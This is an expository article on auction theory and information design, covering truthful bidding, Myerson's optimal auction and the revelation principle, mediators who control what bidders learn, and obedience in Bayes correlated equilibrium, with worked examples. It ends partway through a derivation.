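# Incentive compatibility in auctions when a mediator controls what bidders learn

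## Auctions and truthful bidding when information is fixed

An auction is a way to sell something when the seller does not know how much each buyer would pay. The seller announces rules that determine the winner and the payments from the bids. Because bidders have information the seller lacks, much of auction theory concerns incentive compatibility. An auction is incentive compatible when no bidder expects to gain by reporting dishonestly or, if someone recommends a bid, by ignoring the recommendation.

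For decades, most auction theorists took the bidders' knowledge as given and let the designer choose only the rules. Sellers often also control some of what bidders learn. The owner of an oil field decides which tests prospective buyers may run on it, and an advertising platform decides how much each advertiser learns about the person who will see the ad. A mediator is a party that controls what the bidders or the auctioneer learn before the bidding. Economists have built the theory of mediators largely from the classic model, which has no mediator.

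### The classic model and its two auctions

One seller offers one item to several bidders. Each bidder has a value, the most they would pay for the item. A bidder who wins gains the value minus the price, and a bidder who loses and pays nothing gains zero. Bidders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain.

Values are private when learning everyone else's values would not change a bidder's own. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, illustrates the distinction with a painting. A rival's enjoyment of looking at the painting does not affect what it is worth to anyone else, but a rival's evidence that it is a copy does. The private values assumption rules out the second case.

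Only the bidder knows their own value, but everyone knows the prior distribution it comes from. F(x) is the probability that a value is at most x, and f(x) is the density, which measures how common values near x are. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the 1961 article by Vickrey that founded the field, compares this to a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows, looks at it, and bids without showing it. In the standard version, the draws are independent. A bidder's type is everything they privately know when bidding, which here is only their value.

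Most of the theory concerns two sealed-bid formats, both of which give the item to the highest bidder. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction.

Vickrey showed that in a second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than bid their full value, whatever they believe about their rivals. Their bid affects whether they win, but the price they pay is the highest rival bid. For a bidder with value 0.6 facing a best rival bid of 0.4, every bid above 0.4 wins at a price of 0.4, while a bid of 0.3 loses the auction and misses a gain of 0.2. If the best rival bid is 0.7, the bidder can win only by bidding above their value, and would then pay 0.1 more than the item is worth to them.

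Under the first-price rule, a bidder who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so they bid less. How much less depends on the competition they expect. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that when two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], so that every value in that range is equally likely, each bids half their value in equilibrium. If the rival does so, a bidder with value v who bids b wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. The expected gain is (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. Vickrey found that with N uniform bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N of the value.

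### Honest reports and the revelation principle

An auction design problem has three parts. The rules determine who wins and who pays what. The information is what each participant knows when they act. The reports are the messages bidders may send and their reasons for choosing among them. In the classic problem, the seller controls the rules and which reports are permitted, but not the information.

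The simplest thing to ask of bidders is their type. In a direct mechanism each bidder privately reports a value, and the rules map the reported values to a winner and payments. Incentive compatibility then comes in two strengths:

- Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility: an honest report does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals report.
- Bayesian incentive compatibility: an honest report does at least as well as any other on average, where the average runs over the rivals' possible values and the rivals report honestly.

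The first implies the second. The second-price auction meets both.

Bidders can also stay away, so the auction must satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that no bidder expects to lose by taking part. Myerson imposed this constraint at the interim stage, when a bidder knows their own value but not the others'. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Optimal Auctions* also allows for a stricter ex post version, under which no bidder is worse off once the result is known. An auction in which losers pay something can satisfy the interim constraint but violate the ex post one.

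The seller could run a more complicated mechanism than a direct one, with several rounds or elaborate bidding languages. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to examine these one by one. For any equilibrium of any auction game, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and everyone gets the same expected payoff as in the original equilibrium.

To prove this, we can have the seller ask each bidder for their value and enter the bid that a bidder with that value would have made in the original game. Honest reports then reproduce the original outcome. If a bidder could gain by reporting a false value, they could also have gained in the original game by bidding as though they had that value, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium. In the first-price example, the seller enters a bid of 0.4 for a bidder who has a value of 0.8 and reports it,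 and that bidder cannot gain by reporting anything else. A seller looking for the best possible auction can therefore consider only direct mechanisms in which bidders report honestly.

### Why honesty fixes the payments

Myerson showed that requiring honest reporting tightly restricts an auction's rules. Suppose a bidder's rivals report honestly. Let Q(v) be the probability that the bidder wins after reporting v, and let P(v) be the bidder's expected payment. An honest bidder with value v has an expected payoff of U(v) = v·Q(v) − P(v).

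1. A bidder with value v who reports a lower value s expects v·Q(s) − P(s). That equals U(s) + (v − s)·Q(s), because the bidder wins as often as an honest s would, pays the same, and values each win by v − s more. Honesty requires U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)·Q(s).
2. A bidder with value s must not want to report v either, so U(s) ≥ U(v) − (v − s)·Q(v).
3. Together these give (v − s)·Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)·Q(v). Hence Q(s) ≤ Q(v): the winning probability cannot fall as the value rises.
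4. Divide by v − s and let s approach v. The bidder's expected gain rises with value at the rate Q(v). So U(v) equals U(0), the gain of a bidder with the lowest possible value (taken here to be 0), plus the area under Q between 0 and v.
5. Since P(v) = v·Q(v) − U(v), the expected payment is v·Q(v), minus that area, minus U(0).

The seller can still choose only the constant U(0) in the payments. The participation constraint requires U(0) to be at least zero, and a seller maximizing revenue sets it to zero. Conversely, if Q never decreases and payments follow the formula, honest reporting is optimal.

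The payment formula implies revenue equivalence, meaning that two auctions bring in the same expected revenue if they allocate the item in the same way and leave the lowest type with the same gain. This explains why Vickrey had earlier found equal average prices in the symmetric uniform case.

The area under Q is the bidder's information rent, the surplus they keep because of what they privately know. A bidder with value v can bid as if their value were slightly lower, win as often as a bidder with that lower value, and keep the difference between the two values when they win. The seller has to leave them at least that much. Selling more often to low-value bidders therefore raises the rent the seller must leave to high-value bidders, even when the low-value bidders pay close to what the item is worth to them.

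Virtual value puts a number on that expense. If a bidder with value x wins a little more often, every bidder with a value above x collects a little more rent, and the share of such bidders is 1 − F(x). Weighing this cost against the x that the sale itself can bring in, and dividing by how common value x is, gives

φ(x) = x − (1 − F(x)) / f(x).

In *Lecture 5*, Manyari and Huang (2014) substitute the payment formula into expected revenue and swap the order of integration. They find that expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, provided the lowest types earn no surplus. A seller with no use for the item should therefore give it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep it if every virtual value is negative. This rule is compatible with truthful bidding when φ rises with x, a condition called regularity. When φ falls somewhere, Myerson's solution is to treat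 a range of values alike, so that the winning probability stays constant across that range instead of falling.

### Two uniform bidders, worked through

Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0,1], and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The two values cut the interval into three pieces of equal average length, so the lower value averages 1/3 and the higher one 2/3.

In the second-price auction, both bidders bid their values and the winner pays the lower value, so expected revenue is 1/3. The bidder with the higher value wins, so expected welfare (the winner's value) is 2/3, and the bidders share the remaining 1/3. The payment formula is consistent with this revenue. A bidder with value v wins with probability v, and the area under Q up to v is v²/2, so the expected payment is v² − v²/2 = v²/2. In the first-price auction, the same bidder pays v/2 with probability v,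 so the expected payment is also v²/2.

The virtual value here is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so the seller does better by excluding bidders with values under 1/2. It can do this by setting a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell, of 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values exceed 1/2 and the price is the lower of them, which averages 2/3. With probability 1/2, exactly one value exceeds 1/2, and that bidder pays 1/2. Otherwise the item stays unsold. Expected revenue is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, and Roughgarden (2016) notes in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that no auction for these two bidders can raise more.

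| Two bidders, values uniform on [0,1] | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First-price, no reserve | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second-price, reserve 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 |

The seller gains 1/12 from the reserve and the bidders lose 1/6. The other 1/12 is lost because the seller sometimes keeps an item that a bidder wanted. The best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. With a single uniform bidder it is still 1/2, which gives a revenue of 1/4. The calculation, which maximizes r(1 − r), is in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026).

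These results depend on bidders' values being independent. Step 1 assumes that someone who reports s faces the same odds whatever their true value is, which fails when a bidder's own value is a clue to the rival's. Myerson gave an example with two bidders who each value the item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. The seller charges the winner their full reported value and attaches a side-bet to every report of 10, in which the bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. For an honest low bidder, the bet is worth zero on average. A high bidder who reports 10 loses 15 on it on average, which exactly cancels the expected gain from a chance to buy at 10. The seller collects 70 on average, the item's entire expected value, and the bidders keep no rent. The scheme has a second,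 undesirable equilibrium in which both bidders always report 10. Still, it shows that rents depend on what bidders know about each other as well as about themselves.

### Adding a mediator

A mediator commits to a rule for sending signals, or messages, to the bidders or the auctioneer. The mediator, also called an information designer, may be the seller, a platform or a third party. The announced rule is called the information structure, and it gives the probability of each signal for each possible set of values. Suppose a bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 but the bidder does not yet know it, and the mediator sends "high" when the value is at least 1/2 and "low" otherwise. The bidder's estimate, meaning the expected value given the signal, is then 3/4 after "high" and 1/4 after "low".

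Commitment means that the mediator follows the announced rule whatever it later learns. In Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019), the mediator picks the rule first, then chance determines the facts, and then the players receive their messages and act. Without commitment, a seller acting as mediator would be tempted to send "high" every time, and bidders who expected this would ignore the message. Bergemann and Morris concede that the commitment assumption is problematic in many settings. However, the mediator does not need to know the values to commit to a rule. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test chooses how much it will reveal without knowing the patient's condition.

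Myerson assumed that the distribution of bidders' value estimates is set before the seller chooses the rules, and that nobody involved in the sale can change it. This assumption fails when a mediator controls what bidders learn. His model already allowed bidders to be unsure what the item was worth to them, because he defined a bidder's value as the most they would pay given their current information. A model with a mediator can still assume a shared prior over underlying values, risk neutrality, and bidders who are free to lie.

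When a mediator controls what bidders learn, the designer can no longer take the distribution F as given. The mediator shapes the distribution of bidders' estimates, and therefore their rents, their virtual values and the best reserve. A bidder's reported type may now be an estimate or a signal, and if the mediator recommends bids, bidders must also find it worthwhile to follow them. Bergemann and Morris (2016) compare mechanism design with information design in their lecture slides, *Static Information Design*. Mechanism design holds the information fixed and varies the rules, while information design holds the rules fixed and varies the information. A seller may well control both. Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2001) studied an early version of this joint problem in *Information structures in optimal auctions*, where the seller decides how accurately each bidder learns their value as well as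 who gets the item and at what price. In *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026) treat mechanism design, information design and the joint problem in one framework. Their payment formula is the classic one with the bidder's estimate in place of the value.

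## Truthful reporting when a bidder knows only a signal

Buyers often learn from the seller what an item is worth to them, for example through a free trial of a streaming service or a house inspection arranged by an estate agent. Cai, Li and Wu (2024), in *Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions*, model such cases by assuming that neither side knows the buyers' values at first. The seller acts as the mediator and commits to an information structure for each buyer, who then receives a private signal that even the seller cannot see. This signal is all the buyer privately knows, so it is the buyer's type, and bidders in a direct mechanism report their signals.

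### Incentive compatibility over signals

Suppose a bidder receives the signal s and reports s′, while the rivals honestly report their own signals, written r. The bidder then wins with probability x(s′, r) and pays p(s′, r). Cai and colleagues call the mechanism Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every s and s′,

E[v·x(s, r) − p(s, r) | s] ≥ E[v·x(s′, r) − p(s′, r) | s].

The averages run over the rivals' signals and over the bidder's own value v, which the bidder does not know. Both sides condition on the true signal s, because lying changes the report but not what the bidder believes. The participation constraint requires the left side to be at least zero for every signal.

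This condition looks more complicated than the classic one, but it simplifies. Cai and colleagues assume that values are independent across buyers and that each buyer's signal depends only on that buyer's value. The rivals' signals then contain no information about v, so the average of v·x(s′, r) is the average of v times the average of x(s′, r). Write w(s) for the bidder's estimate, Q(s′) for the overall probability of winning after reporting s′, and P(s′) for the expected payment. The constraint becomes

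w(s)·Q(s) − P(s) ≥ w(s)·Q(s′) − P(s′).

This is the classic constraint with the estimate in place of the value, so everything that follows from the classic constraint, including the payment formula, also applies to estimates.

The simplification relies on payoffs being linear in the value. A bidder who is sure that the item is worth 2 and a bidder who thinks it is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 get the same average payoff from any combination of a winning probability and a payment, so they have the same preferences. Bergemann and colleagues call a bidder's estimate of the value a sufficient statistic for the bidder's preferences, meaning that nothing else in the bidder's belief affects the choice.

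The estimate is no longer sufficient if bidders can learn more on their own. In Tian's (2026) *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, each bidder can pay for a private check, such as an independent appraisal of a painting, after receiving the signal. If the same two bidders are offered the item at a price of 2, the one who is sure of the value would pay nothing for a check. The other would pay up to 0.5, because a check would let that bidder refuse the item when it is worth 1 and buy it when it is worth 3, gaining 1 half the time. In a second-price auction, the highest rival bid acts as the price. Tian shows that the benefit of a successful check is then E[Φ(v) | s] − Φ(w(s)), where Φ(v) is the expected surplus of a bidder who knows that their value is v. Because Φ is convex, this benefit is never negative, and it depends on the bidder's whole belief about the value.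 Two signals with the same estimate can therefore lead to different amounts of checking, and so to different bids.

### Honesty about a belief

A bidder who cannot learn more reports honestly by stating the item's expected value given their signal, which can be far from what the item turns out to be worth.

Online advertising has an extreme version of this gap. *Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions for ad impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one viewer. For an advertiser who gains 1 from a click, an impression is worth 1 if the viewer clicks and 0 otherwise. The platform sends each advertiser a predicted click rate. Its predictions must be calibrated, so that, for example, viewers click on 25% of the impressions with a prediction of 0.25. An advertiser who bids 0.25 after seeing that prediction is bidding honestly,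 even though no impression is worth 0.25.

With calibration, advertisers also need to know less than the standard model assumes. In that model, bidders know the prior and the information structure, and they use Bayes' rule to compute the estimate from the signal. The advertisers in Du and colleagues' model know neither, since platforms usually treat their prediction algorithms as trade secrets. They know only that the predictions are calibrated, so they use the prediction itself as their estimate.

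### Pooling averages the constraints

Withholding information changes the incentive constraints. Suppose the mediator sends the same signal m for several values v₁, …, v_K. Let λ_k be the probability of v_k given m, so the bidder's estimate of the value is w = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_K·v_K. The menu has one option for this signal, with winning probability Q(m) and payment P(m), and may have other options.

1. A bidder who knew that their value was v_k would choose the option for m over another option (Q′, P′) only if v_k·Q(m) − P(m) ≥ v_k·Q′ − P′. There is one such constraint for each value in the pool.
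2. Multiply the constraint for each v_k by λ_k and add them up. The options are the same for every k, so only the value terms change, and they add up to w.
3. The result is w·Q(m) − P(m) ≥ w·Q′ − P′, which is exactly the constraint for a bidder who has seen m.

The pooled bidder's constraint is therefore the probability-weighted average of the constraints for the pooled values. It holds whenever all of those do, and it can hold even when some of them fail, because a bidder's gain if the value is high can make up for the loss if it is low. Setting Q′ and P′ to zero gives the same result for participation. Bidders with other signals face the same options, so their constraints do not change. If a menu treats the pooled values alike, hiding the differences between them can make the constraints easier to satisfy but never harder.

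The drawback of pooling is that the menu must treat bidders with different values alike. If bidders know their values, the seller can sell more often to those with higher values, and truthful reporting requires that it not sell to them less often. Let Q_k be the probability that a bidder who knows their value is v_k wins, and let Q̄ be the average of these probabilities. The average value created is then the average of v_k·Q_k. A pooled bidder who wins with probability Q̄ creates w·Q̄ on average, where w is the average of the v_k. The welfare lost by pooling is the difference, which equals the covariance between value and winning probability. This covariance is never negative, because Q_k does not fall as v_k rises.

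### A buyer worth 1 or 3

The smallest useful example has one buyer, who values the item at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and a seller who values it at 0.

If the buyer knows the value, the item always sells at a price of 1, for revenue of 1. At a price of 3 it sells half the time, for average revenue of 1.5. No other menu does better. Let (Q₁, P₁) and (Q₃, P₃) be the options for the two values. A buyer with value 1 participates only if P₁ ≤ Q₁. A buyer with value 3 reports truthfully only if P₃ ≤ 3Q₃ − 3Q₁ + P₁. Average revenue, (P₁ + P₃)/2, is therefore at most (3Q₃ − Q₁)/2, which is at most 1.5.

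A buyer who knows only the prior estimates the value at 2 and accepts a price of 2, so the seller always collects the item's full average value. Buying at that price gives a payoff of −1 if the value is 1 and +1 if it is 3. The average payoff is 0, so the uninformed buyer's participation constraint just holds, whereas an informed buyer with value 1 would refuse.

In this example, hiding the value does not reduce welfare, because the buyer should always get the item. It does if the item is worth 2 to the seller. Selling to an uninformed buyer at 2 then leaves the seller no better off than keeping the item. The seller does better by letting the buyer learn the value and charging 3. This yields an average of 2.5, because the seller gets 3 half the time and otherwise keeps an item worth 2.

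Both effects appear in an example from Cai and colleagues. Two buyers each have a value of 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. The best signals tell a buyer whether the value is 0, but pool 1 with 2. A buyer who gets the high signal estimates the value at 1.5, and the seller offers the item to the buyers in turn at that price. At least one buyer has the high signal with probability 8/9, so revenue is 4/3. If buyers were fully informed, the seller's best plan would be to charge 2, which would produce a sale with probability 5/9 and raise 10/9. Always giving the item to the buyer with the higher value would create welfare of 13/9. Revenue under the best signals is 1/9 lower than that because the item sometimes goes to a buyer who values it at 1 when the other values it at 2.

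### Regret after the sale

In a second-price auction with known values, a winner who bid truthfully never regrets winning, because the price never exceeds their value. A bidder who knows only a signal may regret winning. For example, a buyer who pays 2 for an item equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 has a 50% chance of losing 1, even though accepting that price was optimal given what they knew.

It therefore matters when the participation constraint applies. Cai and colleagues impose it at the interim stage, when the bidder knows the signal but not the value. An uninformed buyer will then accept any price up to 2. An ex post constraint is stricter, because the buyer must not lose once the value is known. The seller cannot tell the two cases apart when the buyer is uninformed, so the price can be at most 1. Informing the buyer and charging 3 also satisfies the ex post constraint and brings in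 1.5. So in this example, the seller gains from keeping the buyer uninformed only if the buyer has to bear the loss when the item is worth less than the price. A right to return the item for a full refund would have much the same effect as informing the buyer, because a buyer who paid 2 and found the item worth 1 would return it.

The constraint can also apply before the bidder has seen any signal. Cai and colleagues point out that if the seller could charge for information, it could collect the entire surplus by running a second-price auction with fully informed bidders and setting each bidder's fee equal to their expected gain. They rule out such fees because sellers rarely charge for advertisements or inspections. Du and colleagues also judge participation in expectation, so their advertisers can lose money on many individual impressions.

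### Which estimates a mediator can induce

The estimates a mediator gives bidders must average to the prior mean, because a bidder who understands the information structure cannot be too optimistic on average. The estimates also cannot be more spread out than the values.

To make the second limit exact, let F be the distribution of values and G the distribution of estimates. Imagine offering the item at a price t to a buyer who accepts whenever their estimate is above t. The buyer's average gain is E[max(w − t, 0)]. A buyer who knew the value would gain E[max(v − t, 0)], which is at least as much, because that buyer could always ignore the extra detail. G is a mean-preserving contraction of F if the two distributions have the same mean and

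E[max(w − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(v − t, 0)] for every t.

Every information structure satisfies this condition, by the argument just given. Blackwell proved the converse in 1951, that every mean-preserving contraction G of F comes from some information structure. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) relies on this result. A designer can therefore choose the distribution of estimates first and work out the signals afterwards.

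For the buyer whose value is 1 or 3, the condition allows any estimates between 1 and 3 that average 2. For example, the mediator can send "high" with probability 3/4 when the value is 3 and with probability 1/4 when it is 1, and send "low" otherwise. The buyer's estimate is then 2.5 after "high" and 1.5 after "low".

The limit on spread has more effect when the value is uniform on [0,1]. Telling the buyer which half of the range contains the value gives estimates of 1/4 and 3/4, each with probability 1/2. At a price of 1/2, a buyer with these estimates gains 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 on average, the same as a fully informed buyer. Two equally likely estimates cannot be further apart than this. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 have the right mean but would give the buyer an average gain of 0.15 at that price, more than a fully informed buyer could get.

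Blackwell's condition assumes that bidders initially know only the prior. If they already know more, the new estimates must also be at least as spread out as the old ones, since the mediator cannot make anyone forget. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, shows that satisfying both bounds is usually not enough to make a distribution of estimates achievable. In one of his examples, the value is uniform on [0,1], and the bidder starts with a signal that is always L for values below 0.4, always H for values above 0.6, and L or H with equal chance in between. The initial estimates are 0.26 and 0.74. A target of 1/4 and 3/4 satisfies both bounds, yet no further message can produce it. A bidder who saw L knows that the value is at most 0.6, so cannot reach an estimate of 3/4. All such bidders would have to end up at 1/4, but their estimates must average 0.26.

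Sorokin proves that, when the value has a positive density, the two bounds are enough only if the bidder initially knows which interval of a fixed partition contains the value, and nothing more. Otherwise, the designer has to check what is possible separately for each signal the bidder might start with.

### Bidding the estimate in a second-price auction

Vickrey's argument for bidding one's value also works for a bidder who has only an estimate w, provided that rival bids give no further information about the bidder's own value. If the highest rival bid is b, the expected gain from winning is the item's expected value, given the bidder's signal and the fact that the highest rival bid is b, minus the payment b. Under this condition, that expected value is still w, so the gain is w − b. The bidder wants to win exactly when b is below w, and bidding w achieves this whatever the rivals do. A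 bidder who thinks the item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 should therefore bid 2.

Bergemann and colleagues guarantee the condition by assuming that values are independent, that each signal depends only on the receiving bidder's value, and that the signals share no common source of randomness. Bidding the estimate is then a dominant strategy. Revenue equivalence also holds, so first-price and all-pay auctions bring in the same expected revenue as the second-price auction.

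In the earlier example of two uniform bidders with no reserve price, the seller earns 1/3 on average when the bidders know their values. If the mediator tells them nothing, both bid 1/2 and the seller always receives 1/2. Welfare falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because the item goes to a random bidder, but the seller receives all of it. It is harder to determine how much a seller should reveal when there are more bidders.

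Without the condition about rival bids, accurate estimates are not enough to make truthful bidding optimal. Suppose three advertisers, who each value a click at 1, compete for an impression, and either all of them would get a click or none would, with equal probability. If all would, the platform sends each of them a prediction of 0.6. If none would, it sends 0.6 to two of them at random and 0 to the third. The prediction is calibrated: an advertiser sees 0.6 and would get a click with probability 1/2, and sees 0.6 and would not with probability 1/3, so 60% of the advertisers who see 0.6 would get a click. If everyone bids their prediction, the price is always 0.6, but the impression is worth only 0.5 on average, so the winners lose 0.1 per auction. An advertiser who sees 0.6 wins half the time when no click is coming but only a third of the time when one is, so winning lowers the chance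 of a click from 0.6 to 0.5. This is how platform revenue can exceed the full surplus in Du and colleagues' model when they do not impose a participation constraint. They assume that advertisers bid their predictions, but advertisers who understood the scheme would not.

The argument can still fail when the signals are independent of one another. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each signal may also depend on the rivals' values, independent signals can support an equilibrium in which the seller takes the entire surplus, which is 2/3 for two bidders with independent values uniform on [0, 1].

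## Bid recommendations that bidders are willing to follow

When signals can depend on every bidder's value, a bidder's estimate alone no longer determines how much to bid, because the best bid also depends on what rivals have seen and how they will bid. The mediator can do this reasoning for the bidders and send each one a recommended bid. No other kind of signal achieves more, so an analyst can find everything a mediator could bring about by studying recommendations alone, without listing every conceivable set of signals and solving a new auction for each.

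Throughout this section the mediator cannot change the auction's rules. It can only inform.

### Why a recommended bid is enough

In any equilibrium of the auction under any information structure, each signal leads the bidder who receives it to some bid. The mediator can send the bidder that bid instead of the signal. If the bidder would have chosen at random between several bids, the mediator makes the random draw and sends the result.

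Bidders may now know less than before, because several signals can lead to the same bid. They still have no reason to disobey because, as with pooled values, a bid that was best after each of those signals is also best for a bidder who knows only that the signal was one of them. The bids stay the same, and so do the winner and the price. Conversely, a recommendation is itself a signal, so a rule whose recommendations bidders willingly follow is an information structure together with an equilibrium.

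Bergemann and Morris call this a revelation principle. In the classic version, bidders report their types to the seller, who bids on their behalf, whereas here the mediator recommends actions to the bidders, who carry them out. The argument assumes that a single mediator can use any information structure at no cost, that everything happens in one round, and that bidders play the equilibrium the mediator prefers when there are several.

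### The obedience inequality

Obedience is the condition that a bidder who receives a recommended bid does best by following it. Suppose bidder i hears the recommendation b_i and considers bidding b_i′ instead. Obedience requires, for every such pair and for everything that bidder i might already know,

Σ u_i(b_i, b₋ᵢ, θ) · σ(b_i, b₋ᵢ | t, θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ) ≥ Σ u_i(b_i′, b₋ᵢ, θ) · σ(b_i, b₋ᵢ | t, θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ).

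- θ is the state, which in an auction is the list of all bidders' values, and ψ(θ) is its probability under the prior.
- t lists what each bidder knows before hearing from the mediator, and π(t | θ) is the probability of t when the state is θ.
- σ(b_i, b₋ᵢ | t, θ) is the mediator's rule: the probability that it recommends b_i to bidder i and the bids b₋ᵢ to the rivals, given t and θ.
- u_i is bidder i's payoff. In a first-price auction without ties, it is v_i − b_i if b_i is the highest bid and 0 otherwise.

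Both sums run over the rivals' bids, the rivals' information and the state, none of which bidder i sees. Only the payoff differs between the two sides. The weights are the same because bidding b_i′ does not change what bidder i has learned from hearing b_i. Bayes' rule would divide every weight by the overall probability of hearing b_i, which cancels because it is the same on both sides.

The buyer who values an item at 1 or 3 with equal probability gives a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the price is 2.5 and the mediator cannot change it. The mediator recommends buying with probability p₁ when the value is 1 and with probability p₃ when it is 3. Buying loses 1.5 in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second, so a buyer who hears "buy" obeys if

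½ · p₃ · 0.5 − ½ · p₁ · 1.5 ≥ 0, which means p₁ ≤ p₃/3.

A buyer who hears "decline" must also prefer not to buy, which is true whenever the first condition holds. The buyer estimates the value at 2 and never buys without information, but buys half the time with full information. A mediator who wants as many sales as possible recommends buying whenever the value is 3 and a third of the time when it is 1, which raises the chance of a sale to 2/3. The buyer's estimate after "buy" is then exactly 2.5, just high enough for the buyer to follow the recommendation. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) makes the same calculation for a regulator who wants depositors to stay with a bank that may be insolvent.

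### Bayes correlated equilibrium

A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a rule that recommends actions based on the true state and the players' information, and that satisfies obedience. By the revelation principle for recommendations, a mediator can bring about an outcome if and only if it comes from a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

This mediator is omniscient, meaning it can base its recommendations on what bidders already know without asking them. A mediator that had to ask bidders would also need to give them a reason to answer truthfully, and could achieve less.

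Even an omniscient mediator can lose influence when bidders know more at the start. Suppose the buyer facing the price of 2.5 has an appraisal that gives the correct value, 1 or 3, with probability 0.9. After an appraisal of 3, the buyer's estimate is 2.8, so the buyer would buy without a recommendation. After an appraisal of 1, the estimate is only 1.2, and the buyer will obey only if the mediator recommends buying in at most 1 in 27 of the cases where the value is 1. Over both appraisals, the highest possible p₁ falls from 1/3 to 2/15. If the appraisal is correct with probability only 0.6, the buyer's estimate is at most 2.2. The buyer would then decline after either appraisal without a recommendation, and the mediator can still reach 1/3. Bergemann and Morris found both patterns in the bank example. They also proved that, in every game, giving the players more information either shrinks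 the set of Bayes correlated equilibria or leaves it unchanged.

The set of obedient rules is easy to compute because its constraints are linear in the probabilities σ that the mediator chooses. In the obedience inequality, each σ is multiplied only by payoffs and prior probabilities, which are fixed, and the requirement that probabilities be non-negative and add up to 1 is also linear. With finitely many bids, types and states, the feasible rules therefore form a region with flat sides. For the buyer above, it is the triangle of pairs (p₁, p₃) with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1), which correspond to no information, full information and the sales-maximizing rule. Tossing a coin to choose between two obedient rules gives another obedient rule, whether or not the bidders learn the result. Expected revenue is linear in σ as well, so finding the rule that maximizes it is a linear program,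 which computers solve routinely. The region does not depend on the mediator's goal, so an analyst can compute it once and then look for the point that suits the seller, the bidders or anyone else.

If there is no uncertainty about the state, obedience reduces to correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. *Correlated and Coarse equilibria of Single-item auctions* (2016) proves that in a first-price auction where everyone knows all the values, every correlated equilibrium has the same winning probabilities and payments as some mixture of simple equilibria. In each of these simple equilibria, the bidder with the highest value wins at a price between the second-highest value and the highest. Private recommendations therefore cannot push the price below the second-highest value unless the mediator also controls what bidders know about the values.

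### A real mediator and an imaginary one

So far the mediator has been a real party, such as a platform, that commits to a rule. Bergemann and Morris put more weight on a second use of the same mathematics, in which there is no actual mediator. An economist studying an auction usually does not know what the bidders knew, since they may have commissioned surveys, heard rumours or looked at each other's past bids. Whatever they learned, their equilibrium behaviour is some Bayes correlated equilibrium, so the lowest and highest revenue across all such equilibria are bounds that hold for every possible information structure. The economist finds these bounds by imagining a mediator who tries to make revenue as low or as high as possible.

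The assumption of commitment matters only if the mediator is real. If the mediator is imaginary, we need to assume only that bidders share a prior and play an equilibrium. The limits also apply to real mediators, so no platform can achieve an outcome outside them, whatever its aims.

### Three information structures for one first-price auction

Obedience is most informative when it rules out a lot, and a first-price auction is a good place to test it. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, found the lowest distribution of winning bids that any information structure and equilibrium can produce. Their short introduction to that paper, which has the same main title, starts with two bidders and no reserve price. The item has a common value v, the same for both bidders, which is uniform on [0,1]. One of the bidders always gets the item,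 so the seller and the bidders share an average total of 1/2, and the bidders' information affects only how that total is split.

Suppose first that both bidders have the same information. They then have the same estimate of the item's value, and competition drives the price up to it. If both know v, the price is v, and if neither knows anything, the price is 1/2. Revenue averages 1/2 either way, and the bidders' expected profit is zero. The same holds for any signal the mediator sends publicly.

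Now suppose that one bidder knows v and the other knows nothing. In equilibrium, the informed bidder bids v/2 and the uninformed one bids a random amount, uniform between 0 and 1/2. Each is doing the best they can:

- An informed bidder who bids b wins with probability 2b and expects (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2.
- An uninformed bidder who bids b wins when v is below 2b. The item is then worth b on average, which is exactly the price, so every bid up to 1/2 yields zero.

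The winning bid is the higher of two independent draws from [0, 1/2], which averages 1/3. The informed bidder expects a payoff of v²/2, or 1/6 on average.

In the third structure, neither bidder knows the value, but each has private evidence about it. The mediator gives the bidders independent signals s₁ and s₂, each below x with probability √x. Both are below x with probability √x × √x = x, so the higher signal is uniform on [0,1], like the value. The mediator can therefore arrange for the higher signal to equal the value. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal s bids s/3, which is the average of the rival's signal given that it is below s. The winning bid is then v/3, and revenue averages 1/6.

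| Two bidders, common value uniform on [0,1] | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same information | 1/2 | 0 |
| One knows the value, the other nothing | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Independent signals, the higher equal to the value | 1/6 | 1/3 |

To check that bidding s/3 is an equilibrium, suppose the rival follows it and a bidder with signal s bids r/3 instead. This bid wins when the rival's signal is below r. This happens with probability √r.

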